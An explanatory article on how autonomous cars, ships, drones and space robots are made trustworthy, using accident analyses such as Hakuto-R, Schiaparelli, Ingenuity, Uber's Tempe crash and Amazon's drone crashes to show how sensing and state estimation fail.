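# Safety and trust in driverless cars, autonomous ships, drones and space robots

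## The four kinds of machine and what makes them hard to trust

Driverless cars, autonomous ships, drones and space robots move through the physical world and choose their own actions with little or no human control. Examples include a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, a rover that steers between rocks on Mars, and a drone that retraces its path out of a mine after losing its radio link. Engineers call such machines autonomous systems. The term also covers some software, such as high-frequency trading programs, but software has no body that could collide with a person.

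Designers let these machines choose their own actions because nobody can list in advance every situation the machines will meet. For the same reason, nobody can test them in every situation, which is a basic reason they are hard to trust.

### Autonomy, automation and remote control

People tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system works out how. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give this short definition in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written on behalf of a working group of the IEEE, the international engineering society. They say the field has no agreed definition, so they list some characteristics that most researchers accept: the system makes its own decisions towards a goal, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings.

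Whether a machine counts as autonomous depends largely on its surroundings. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without human help, perhaps on clever software, but its owners control everything it will encounter and can therefore predict everything it will do. Leahy and colleagues call this automation rather than autonomy. Intelligence doesn't determine whether a machine is autonomous, since even quite simple machines can behave in complicated ways when they interact with a complicated environment.

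Under remote control, a person elsewhere makes the decisions. This is easy to mistake for autonomy because in both cases there may be nobody aboard. The Legal 500's *Autonomous Ships, Emerging Risks* (2026) sets out a scale from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, that distinguishes the two. At degree zero the crew does everything, and at degree one a crew works with some automated processes. At degree two someone ashore or elsewhere controls the ship while seafarers stay aboard. At degree three the ship is still controlled remotely but has no seafarers aboard, so it is uncrewed but not autonomous. The ship's own operating system makes the decisions only at degree four.

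Many real machines make some decisions alone and leave others to people. NASA's Perseverance rover has been on Mars since 2021. Engineers on Earth plan each of its days, and scientists choose its destinations. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* reports that once the rover starts to drive, its navigation software charts the course and deals with unexpected obstacles. Asking which decisions the rover makes alone is more useful than asking whether it "is autonomous".

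### One pass through the loop

All four kinds of machine repeat the same cycle: sense, estimate, decide, act. Take a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second. A woman is walking towards the kerb 40 metres ahead. (The numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic is real.)

The car's cameras record light, its radar measures distance and closing speed with radio waves, and its lidar measures distance with laser pulses. None of these signals comes labelled "pedestrian", so software has to combine them, usually with a map, into a state estimate, which is the machine's best guess of where it is, how it is moving and what surrounds it. Here the estimate contains the car's own lane and speed and a person two metres from the kerb, walking at 1.4 metres a second. Each of these entries could be somewhat wrong.

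The software must then decide whether to brake. At her present pace the woman reaches the kerb in about 1.4 seconds and the car reaches the crossing in 2.9, so she may be in the road when it arrives, or she may stop and wait. If half a second passes between light entering the camera and the brakes biting, the car travels 7 metres before it starts to slow. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, takes another 32. The car can therefore stop comfortably within the 40 metres available, but only if the software decides to brake now, before anyone knows what she will do. If it waits until she steps off the kerb, the car is 20 metres away, and stopping takes about 21 metres, including the half-second delay, even with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

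Then the car acts by braking, which changes its speed and position. The sensors pick up the new situation, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

Errors pass down the chain. If the software has classed the woman as a signpost, the car will hit her even if the planner reasons flawlessly and the brakes work perfectly. Leahy and colleagues make a related point about a simple rule, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". The rule covers what the car perceives, what it decides and how it carries out the decision, and engineers describe each of these in different terms, with different mathematics. They may manage to verify any one of them, but verifying a claim about the whole car is much harder because it has to connect all three descriptions.

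The cycle looks much the same in orbit. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, includes a case about a service vehicle that removes space debris. The vehicle has a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper. It must find a suitable place to grip the target, capture it, and pull it in without a collision.

### Operating conditions

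Each machine is designed and approved only for certain operating conditions (the road industry says "operational design domain"), meaning particular places, weather, speeds and traffic. A driverless taxi might operate in one part of a city, by day and night, but not in snow. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, expect developers to start with a narrow set of conditions, such as motorway driving, and widen it as the technology matures.

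The conditions in which a driverless car is allowed to operate can also narrow. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had been selling freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), the department acted because three of the cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and another incident the next day involved Highway Patrol vehicles. A video shows a Waymo car trying to get around the patrol vehicles while they held back traffic. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market, though its service could still use city streets. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* notes that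 freeway testing with trained specialists continues.

The episode shows why operating conditions are harder to define than they look. A company can tell its cars to keep off freeways because freeways are marked on a map. But a work zone on a freeway can move overnight, and a rolling police roadblock can move within minutes. A rule to avoid them only works if the car's sensors and software can recognise them on arrival, so the rule depends on the same technology whose mistakes it was meant to limit.

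Machines that operate away from roads have less structure to rely on. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues includes a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite positioning doesn't work, and an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes or cables through currents its designers only partly know. Leahy and colleagues want a general version of the road industry's concept that would cover machines like these.

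### How the four compare in late 2026

Driverless cars are the furthest along of the four. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 markets, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Data from California's utilities regulator make that scale believable. Hubbard (2026) uses them in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September alone, or roughly 357,000 a week.

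Shipping is far from this. According to The Legal 500, there are no degree-four ships in the world, and most ships labelled "autonomous" sail short routes. The best known of them, the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, has been in commercial service since 2022. An article in a legal directory is weak evidence for a worldwide count, but reports in the trade press are consistent with it. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes most recent ventures in AI navigation as help for the crew on the bridge. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the ship-classification society ABS, sees attention moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. The IMO's first code for autonomous ships took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships*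 explains that the code is voluntary, covers only cargo ships, and keeps a human master responsible at all times.

Drones inspect, survey and deliver in many countries, but the number in use would be a poor measure of autonomy, because it would include both those that a person steers with a handset and those that fly a route by themselves.

In space the numbers are tiny. Perseverance completed its 42.195th kilometre, a marathon, on 14 June 2026, after five years and four months of driving, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA.)

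The times and delays in the table are orders of magnitude, and a particular machine may fall outside them.

| | Driverless cars | Autonomous ships | Drones | Space robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to react | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Often minutes in open water, less in harbour | Seconds or less near obstacles | Hours for a rover on the ground; seconds during a landing or a capture |
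| Is stopping safe? | Often, but not in a live lane or on a railway crossing | Partly: a stopped ship drifts and is in others' way | Only for a while: hovering drains the battery, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover | Usually for a parked rover; impossible during a landing |
| Who can be hurt | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles | Crews of other vessels, anyone aboard, people ashore | People below, occupants of other aircraft | Usually nobody, except near a crewed spacecraft |
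| Signal delay to a human | Well under a second | Around a second or less by satellite | A fraction of a second, if the link holds | About 3 to 22 minutes each way for Mars |
| Chance of repair | Daily, at a depot | In port; at sea an uncrewed vessel has no one to mend it | After landing, if it lands whole | Almost none by hand; new software by radio |
| Operating experience | 271.3 million miles without a human driver (Waymo alone, to June 2026) | Few ships, mostly on short routes | Many flights, with very mixed degrees of autonomy | 42 km for Perseverance by June 2026 |

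The rover has far more time to react than the car, but far less help. On its record day in June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025), an average of 2.6 centimetres a second. At that speed it would need about nine minutes to cover the 14 metres that the car at the crossing covers in one second. If its software is unsure about a rock, the rover can halt, losing little except time. But an instruction from Earth takes minutes to arrive, and no mechanic will ever reach it. A taxi company can send somebody with a tow truck, but not within the 1.4 seconds before the woman reaches the kerb.

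Stopping safely is hardest for drones, because an aircraft that can't continue its flight still has to come down somewhere. A large ship has more time to react than a car, but it needs that time because its heavy hull responds slowly to the rudder and engine.

The Waymo mileage in the bottom row is the company's own figure, from five metropolitan areas, and is roughly ten million times the distance that Perseverance has driven. That is enough driving to begin to count injuries per million miles and compare them with human drivers. Perseverance's 42 kilometres are too few to estimate the rate of anything rare, so the case for trusting a rover has to rest almost entirely on its design and on tests before launch. But Waymo compares its crash rates with human driving on surface streets, so a good result tells a regulator little about work zones on freeways.

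### Trust and trustworthiness

Mousavi and colleagues define trust as the belief or attitude that a system will help its user reach a goal, particularly when the situation is uncertain. A machine is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, regardless of how people feel about it, so people may happily ride in a dangerous car or refuse to board a safe one.

Mousavi and colleagues say that for an ordinary machine, being trustworthy mostly means being reliable. For machines that make their own decisions, they add a second requirement, "beneficiality", which means that those decisions serve the people the machine is supposed to serve. They give the example of the robot assassin in *The Terminator*, which would be more dangerous if it were reliable, and also mention machines that quietly pollute more than the law allows. The requirement applies to more ordinary behaviour in the four kinds of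 machine discussed here. For example, a driverless taxi that reliably gets its passenger there on time by squeezing past police cars has a fault that a reliability figure based on completed trips would not reveal.

The people involved should have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on a machine as much as its dependability warrants. A supervisor who trusts it too much stops watching, and people who trust it too little forgo a machine that would have been safer than the alternative. Trust also has to be calibrated to each task. In December 2026, a few weeks after it stopped driving on freeways, Waymo let teenagers aged 13 to 17 ride alone in six more cities with a parent's permission, Infobae reports. A parent could reasonably accept a city ride but refuse a freeway ride in the same car.

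Half a million rides a week show how much people rely on the cars, but we need different evidence to judge whether that acceptance is well founded. Mousavi and colleagues thought that users' lack of trust was the underlying obstacle to full autonomy in many uses. For taxis in American cities, that now looks doubtful, because people did use them and a regulator intervened, partly on behalf of road workers who had never chosen to deal with a driverless car. Passengers are only some of the people whose trust matters, and by Hubbard's account Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

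### Why researchers study the four together

The same people often work on several of these machines, despite the differences shown in the table, because all four kinds share the loop and the trouble with testing it.

In Britain, a £33 million programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems linked a set of research "nodes", each on one aspect of trust such as resilience or security, through a central hub. Mousavi and colleagues describe its Verifiability Node, which began in November 2020 and studies how to establish that a machine meets its requirements. Its researchers hold that no single method is enough. A mathematical proof may cover the decision rules, simulation may cover the traffic, and a monitor may watch for anomalies during operation; the hard part is combining the results into one verdict. They develop the methods on shared cases, including a firefighting drone and a robot arm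 that helps people dress. In the longer term, they propose a store of components that come with verification evidence, so that developers need not start from nothing each time. They also expect proof to make people more willing to trust a machine. That is plausible, but in the article they argue for it without testing it.

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, with funding from Lloyd's Register Foundation, studied what argument and evidence should persuade someone that a machine is safe enough to use. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case.

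The IEEE group lists the problems that remain unsolved, and Leahy and colleagues trace most of them to two sources. One is uncertainty, especially about things nobody thought of at design time. The other is context, meaning the laws, customs and ethical expectations that surround a decision, which engineers used to deal with before the machine was switched on.

- **Requirements.** People expect a human driver to act "reasonably", and no one knows how to write that down completely for a machine. Even a numerical requirement is awkward. The paper's example is fewer than one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways. To show that by driving alone, with 95% confidence, a fleet would need about three million hours without a single accident, which is more than three years of continuous running for 100 cars that nobody has yet verified. Engineers therefore have to break the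 target down into requirements on sensors, brakes and software, and then show that the pieces add up.
- **Leaving the expected conditions.** A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened. It cannot work out whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether. And a machine that has strayed outside its operating conditions is in a different predicament from one whose internal model of those conditions was wrong to begin with. Engineers lack good methods for telling these apart.
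- **New kinds of software.** Planners compose actions on the spot, and diagnostic programs infer what has gone wrong. Both depend on models of the machine and its surroundings, so someone has to verify the models as well as the code. Established practice, such as measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, has no agreed equivalent for a model.
- **Different audiences.** A regulator, an insurer, a passenger and a bystander each need the evidence in a different form.

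Each of these problems affects more than one kind of machine, and recent work has not solved them. In their June 2026 report, Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, although the report is based on discussions held two years earlier.

The four fields can share methods for gathering evidence that a machine can be trusted, but each machine needs its own evidence. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops that treated road, air and space together, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) insist that an assurance argument holds only in its intended context, with the surroundings, faults and attackers it assumes. Evidence that a drone can find its way home through a mine is therefore not evidence that a ship can navigate in fog.

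## How sensing and position estimates go wrong

The car at the pedestrian crossing could decide well only if its state estimate was roughly right. A state estimate can be badly wrong even when every sensor works. In several of the best-documented accidents, the software received a correct reading but interpreted it wrongly.

### From readings to an estimate

In March 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, listed the car's sensors in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had one lidar on the roof with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars, eleven cameras, and twelve ultrasonic sensors for distances of up to 5 metres. Each radar alternated between a narrow scan that reached 180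 metres and a wide one that reached 65. The car used satellite positioning to find its position when the driving software engaged, then located itself mainly by matching lidar data against a map that Uber had made in advance.

Each type of sensor has its own weakness. A camera doesn't measure distance directly. Radar gives only a rough outline of an object, and lidar pulses bounce off rain and dust as well as solid objects. An altimeter measures the distance to the ground directly below, so its reading rises both when the machine climbs and when the ground falls away.

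Most autonomous systems also carry an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. It works without a view of the outside world, but the software adds up its readings to get speed, position and orientation, so the errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the estimated position will be off by 18 metres after a minute.

Engineers therefore combine the sensors with a filter, a short calculation that the software repeats many times a second. The best known is the Kalman filter. For a single quantity such as altitude, with a plausibility check added, it works like this:

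1. **Predict.** The filter takes the last estimate and the machine's known motion and calculates what the altitude should be now. Call this x, with a standard deviation (typical error) of p.
2. **Compare.** The altimeter supplies a reading z, with a typical error of r. The filter calculates the difference, d = z − x. If all is well, d is scattered around zero with a standard deviation of √(p² + r²).
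3. **Check.** If d is larger than some chosen multiple of that figure, the filter discards the reading.
4. **Weight.** Otherwise the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is K = p² / (p² + r²), so the new estimate is x + Kd, and its typical error shrinks to p√(1 − K).

When the prediction is poor, K is near 1 and the filter mostly follows the reading; when the sensor is noisy, K is near 0 and the filter barely changes its estimate. Step 3 checks each reading against the prediction because sensors occasionally return wildly wrong values, and a single one could ruin a good estimate. Because the check relies on the prediction, it only protects the machine while the prediction is roughly right.

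### A correct reading thrown away

In this example, which uses invented numbers but follows a real accident, a lander is descending towards the Moon at a steady 50 metres a second. The filter predicts an altitude of 9,950 metres, with a typical error of 40 metres. The altimeter's typical error is 30 metres, so the reading and the prediction should differ by about √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres. The designers have set the limit at five times that, or 250 metres.

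The altimeter reads 9,980 metres, which differs from the predicted altitude by 30 metres, so the filter accepts the reading. K is 1,600 / 2,500 = 0.64, the new estimate is 9,969 metres, and its typical error falls to 24 metres.

A second later the lander crosses the rim of a crater and the ground below it drops by 3,000 metres. The filter predicts 9,919 metres, and its typical error is back at 40 metres because every prediction adds some uncertainty. The altimeter correctly reads 12,930 metres, but the difference of 3,011 metres is sixty times the typical difference, so the filter discards the reading.

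The filter rejects the next reading too, because the true altitude and the estimate both fall by 50 metres a second and the gap between them stays at about 3,000 metres. The uncertainty in the filter's prediction grows as it goes on without an accepted reading, and this widens the limit. At the rate in this example, the limit would take nearly six minutes to reach 3,000 metres. The estimate reaches zero after 198 seconds, when the limit is still below 2,300 metres, and the software registers a landing 3 kilometres above the ground.

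A wider limit would have let in the correct reading, but it would also let in a faulty reading that was 3 kilometres off. With K at 0.64, a single one of those would shift the estimate by more than 1,900 metres. Better remedies are to put a terrain map into the prediction, so that it accounts for the rim, and to have the software look at the rejected readings as a group. Here each was 50 metres lower than the one before, as readings from a healthy altimeter should be. This pattern is a good reason to doubt the prediction as well as the sensor, though it isn't proof, because a sensor with a constant offset would produce it too.

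The real accident happened on 26 April 2023 to the Japanese company ispace's first Hakuto-R lander. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the altimeter from then on. The lander completed its braking sequence and slowed to less than 1 metre a second, upright, with an estimated altitude of zero, when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

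A 3-kilometre cliff doesn't account for all of a 5-kilometre error, and ispace does not explain the rest. Errors that built up after the lockout are one plausible source, because altimeter readings could no longer correct them.

The filter's designers had included the check to protect the lander against a broken altimeter. The company says the failure happened partly because it moved the landing site after the critical design review (the formal examination of a detailed design) in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the approach. This is the company's own analysis, but it is easier to believe because it blames the company's software and testing. ispace lost its second lander in June 2025. The data stopped at an altitude of 192 metres while the craft was descending faster than planned, and Science Japan reports that an altitude sensor may have malfunctioned.

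### A failed check that changed nothing

ispace's lander trusted its estimate over its altimeter. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli module had crashed on Mars in October 2016 after its software did roughly the opposite.

According to *EXOMARS 2016*, by ESA's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the module began to swing about 2.5 times a second when its parachute opened. The swing was faster than its inertial unit could measure, so the unit raised a flag to signal that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the module was turning steadily at that limit, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees. The module was soon hanging upright and almost still beneath its parachute, but the software still estimated that it was nearly upside down.

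Nothing went visibly wrong for almost a minute. Then the radar altimeter switched on and began to send accurate readings. The radar measures distance along the module's own axis, so the software has to multiply by the cosine of the tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a correct distance of 4,000 metres would become an altitude of roughly minus 3,900 metres. The software had no rule to reject a negative altitude while the spacecraft was still falling.

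The software had a check that compared the radar with the inertial data, and the check failed, as it should have. After more than five seconds of failure, the software used the radar anyway, because its designers had reasoned that the module couldn't land without it. They were right about that, and the radar was working correctly. The error was in the module's estimated orientation, which the software never checked.

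The negative altitude led the module to release its parachute and back shell and fire its thrusters. The rule for switching the thrusters off depended on the module's total energy, which combined height and speed. The calculated altitude was several kilometres below zero, so the module would have had to be falling at more than 160 metres a second for its speed to outweigh the negative height term. The software cut the thrusters after three seconds, although the planned burn was 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell the last 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres a second.

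When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. ispace's designers chose to trust the prediction and Schiaparelli's chose to trust the radar, and each choice would have been right for some other fault. Schiaparelli lacked a test against facts that hold on any descent. According to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*, the inquiry thought that the module could have landed safely despite the gyro error if other checks had been in place.

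Ground tests were unlikely to expose the problem. The simulations left out the sideways disturbances of an opening parachute, and engineers could not feed realistic motion into the inertial unit on the test bench. The main simulator combined many smaller models, and Tolker-Nielsen remarks that a mistake in any one of them "can ruin everything".

### Ground with nothing to track

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, had too few readings rather than a wrong one. Its software tracked pebbles and other features from one image to the next, using a camera that pointed downwards. It could calculate the helicopter's speed over the ground from its height and the rate at which those features drifted across the view. At a height of 5 metres, a drift of 0.1 radians a second means a speed of 0.5 metres a second.

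That geometry requires features to track, and it gives a true speed only if the ground is about as far away as the software assumes. Mars Daily's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*, a copy of NASA's text, explains that engineers built the system for flat, pebbly terrain and needed it for five flights. By Flight 72, the helicopter had reached steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

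Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a simple hop. NTD's *NASA Identifies Why Mars Helicopter 'Ingenuity' Crashed on Its Final Flight* describes a climb to 40 feet (12 metres), a hover of 4.5 seconds and a descent at about 1 metre a second. Contact ended after 32 seconds. Most likely, the software found too little to track and misjudged the helicopter's sideways speed, so it touched down while still moving sideways and its rotor blades broke.

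The evidence is thinner than for the two landers. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* says the navigation system's failure to provide accurate data "likely" started the chain of events. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, accepted that several scenarios fit the data. According to SpaceNews, he told a December 2024 meeting of the American Geophysical Union that the root cause was bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

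Still, Ingenuity and Hakuto-R both flew over ground that their navigation software did not suit. For Ingenuity that is partly a mark of success, since it made 67 more flights than planned. But its first 71 flights were weak evidence that the next would succeed, because the outcome depended on the ground beneath it.

### How Uber's car lost track of a pedestrian

On the road, the estimate also has to cover what other people are doing. Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. At about 44 mph (20 metres a second), that was more than 100 metres away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her after that:

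| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
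| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong classifications need not have been fatal on their own, because a car should avoid a moving object whatever it's called. The worse mistake was that the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time it changed the label. It needed at least two positions to work out that something was moving, and after each change it had only one. So it treated the woman as stationary, or assumed she was travelling along the road as a vehicle or bicycle in that lane usually would, when she was walking across it.

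Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The full report adds that the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her observed speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped in about 42, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly to brake. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator when it began. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could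 no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow full braking just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left.

The car could have braked harder. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had started braking at that rate 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed roughly 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than 39 mph.

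Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to it. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

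After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune reports that Uber claimed the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The claim is believable because the engineers knew exactly which case they had to fix, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual object.

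Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined a case in which driverless cars from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox may have wrongly anticipated collisions and braked too hard, which puts people in the car behind at risk. Zoox recalled the software and had updated the affected cars by November 2024. A designer who sets the threshold for braking has to accept some false alarms and some missed hazards. Uber's mistake was to reduce false alarms with a delay that used up nearly all the time left for braking, and to rely on one distracted person to intervene.

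### Backup sensors and common causes

The usual defence against a bad reading is to add a second independent sensor, or preferably two more, so that the system can reject a reading that disagrees with the majority. Amazon's delivery drones once used this approach.

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones were returning to a landing pad at the company's test range in Oregon. The first cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that false lidar readings led the software to calculate that the drones had landed, so it shut down the propellers, as it should after a real landing.

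The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched down. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in midair would not have been enough to confirm a landing, because neither prong would have been pushed in. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30, perhaps because the new drone drops its parcels from about 13 feet instead of landing in gardens.

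Amazon calls this account misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the accident. She also said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, but she declined to explain how the replacement works. Amazon's general point is fair, since prongs can jam or break and a simpler machine has fewer parts to fail. But the replacement did not stop two drones from shutting down in mid-air in December 2024.

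Reports also differ on whether rain helped trigger the failure. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that a software update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, and DroneDJ (2025) repeated this. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions only an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The update is therefore well established as the cause, but rain's role is doubtful.

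Either way, the two crashes were linked. Both drones had the same sensors and new software and flew in the same conditions, so an error in one was likely to occur in the other. Engineers call this a common cause, and it limits the protection that duplicate equipment can provide. Schiaparelli carried two sets of radar electronics, but the second set didn't help because the fault lay in the single inertial unit. An attacker can also create a common cause, for example by jamming every receiver in an area at once.

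### Unexpected objects, weather and waves

A state estimate often includes information that somebody entered in advance and the machine has never sensed. Two recent drone accidents show that such information can go out of date quickly or be wrong from the start.

On the morning of 1 October 2025, Amazon's ground crew in Tolleson, Arizona, scanned the area for obstacles at 6:58 and found none. Workers put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00, but the next scan wasn't due until around midday, so Amazon's procedure missed it. At 9:49, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent copy of the public record, the crane operator felt a drone hit the boom. A second drone still left the delivery centre at 9:56 and hit the same crane at 9:58. The record gives no cause, so it's unclear whether the drones' own sensors missed the crane or detected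 it too late.

The other accident involved the Pelican Cargo, an uncrewed cargo aircraft, in March 2026. Its mission plan listed the trees near the landing site as 46 feet tall, but the planners had overlooked one that was about 15 feet taller than those around it. The aircraft's wing struck that tree while landing. The aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor. NTSB Reports (2026) includes the investigators' view that such a sensor could have detected the tree and aborted the landing.

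Cars that rely on detailed maps face the same difficulty with flooded roads and new construction zones. They can sense these obstacles directly, but their software then has to interpret objects that may not have appeared in its training data. Software that sorts everything into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles will put a crane, a fallen mattress or a horse into the wrong class or label it "unknown". The case of Uber's car shows that the "unknown" label is safe only if the software keeps tracking the object and keeps the car clear of it.

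Weather creates a different problem because it degrades several sensors at once. Fog hides objects from cameras and scatters lidar pulses, so both may fail together, while radar works through fog but gives much less detail. Early in 2025, Amazon paused its drone deliveries, explaining in a statement quoted by Claims Journal that dust in the Phoenix area could produce inaccurate altitude data in "extremely rare cases". According to FLYING, the company discovered the problem only after it had begun flying in the Arizona desert.

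Waves reflect a ship's radar, and the echoes, known as sea clutter, can be as strong as those from a small wooden or plastic boat. A common remedy is to wait for several radar sweeps, because a boat lasts longer than a wave. Suppose that the software reports an object only if it appears in at least three of five sweeps. If a patch of waves produces a false echo in 10% of sweeps, the rule cuts false alarms to slightly under 1%. But a small boat that sits low between the swells might show up in only 30% of sweeps, and the software would then report it just 16% of the time. Requiring only two sweeps raises the boat's chances to 47%, but false alarms go back up to 8%. These figures assume that each sweep is independent. Real waves last for several seconds, so the true performance is worse. There is often time to wait for more sweeps in open water, but not in a crowded harbour.

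### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

The longest-running argument about sensors concerns cars. Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, whereas Waymo's carry cameras, radar and lidar.

The first argument for relying on cameras is that people drive by sight, without lasers. Road signs, lane markings and brake lights are made to be seen, so a car needs cameras to read them anyway. Cameras are also cheap, so a carmaker can fit them to every car it sells and learn from far more driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has gone further and argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between conflicting sensor readings.

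Several of the accidents above support part of this. Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R both crashed because their software resolved a disagreement wrongly. Uber's car had twenty sensors, counting the cameras, radars and lidar facing every direction, and the first to detect Herzberg did so with time to spare. Better software would have helped where more hardware would not.

One argument against relying on cameras alone is that their software has to infer how far away an object is, and it does so less reliably when the object is unfamiliar, the light is poor or the surface is blank. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity, for example, got into trouble over sand that had no features for its camera to track. Lidar measures the distance to a solid object whether or not the software can identify it. The comparison between cameras and human eyes also has limits, because people use a lifetime's understanding of the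 world to interpret what they see, and they still crash in fog and darkness.

Using only one kind of sensor avoids the disagreement Musk described, but that sensor can still be wrong, and the car has no other kind to reveal the error. Without the prongs, Amazon's drones had no disagreement to resolve, or at least none that stopped them from cutting the power.

How much a second kind of sensor helps depends on how often it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose a camera system misses an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters and lidar misses one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would miss only once in 10 million encounters, a thousandfold improvement on the camera alone. But if fog makes both miss in one encounter out of 100,000, it causes nearly all the joint misses, and the improvement is only about tenfold.

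False alarms are an argument against adding a second sensor. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both, and if it waits for the two to agree, it will miss any obstacle that either one misses. Good software does better than either rule by weighting each sensor according to the conditions, but developers have to build it and show that it works, which is the strongest part of the camera-only argument.

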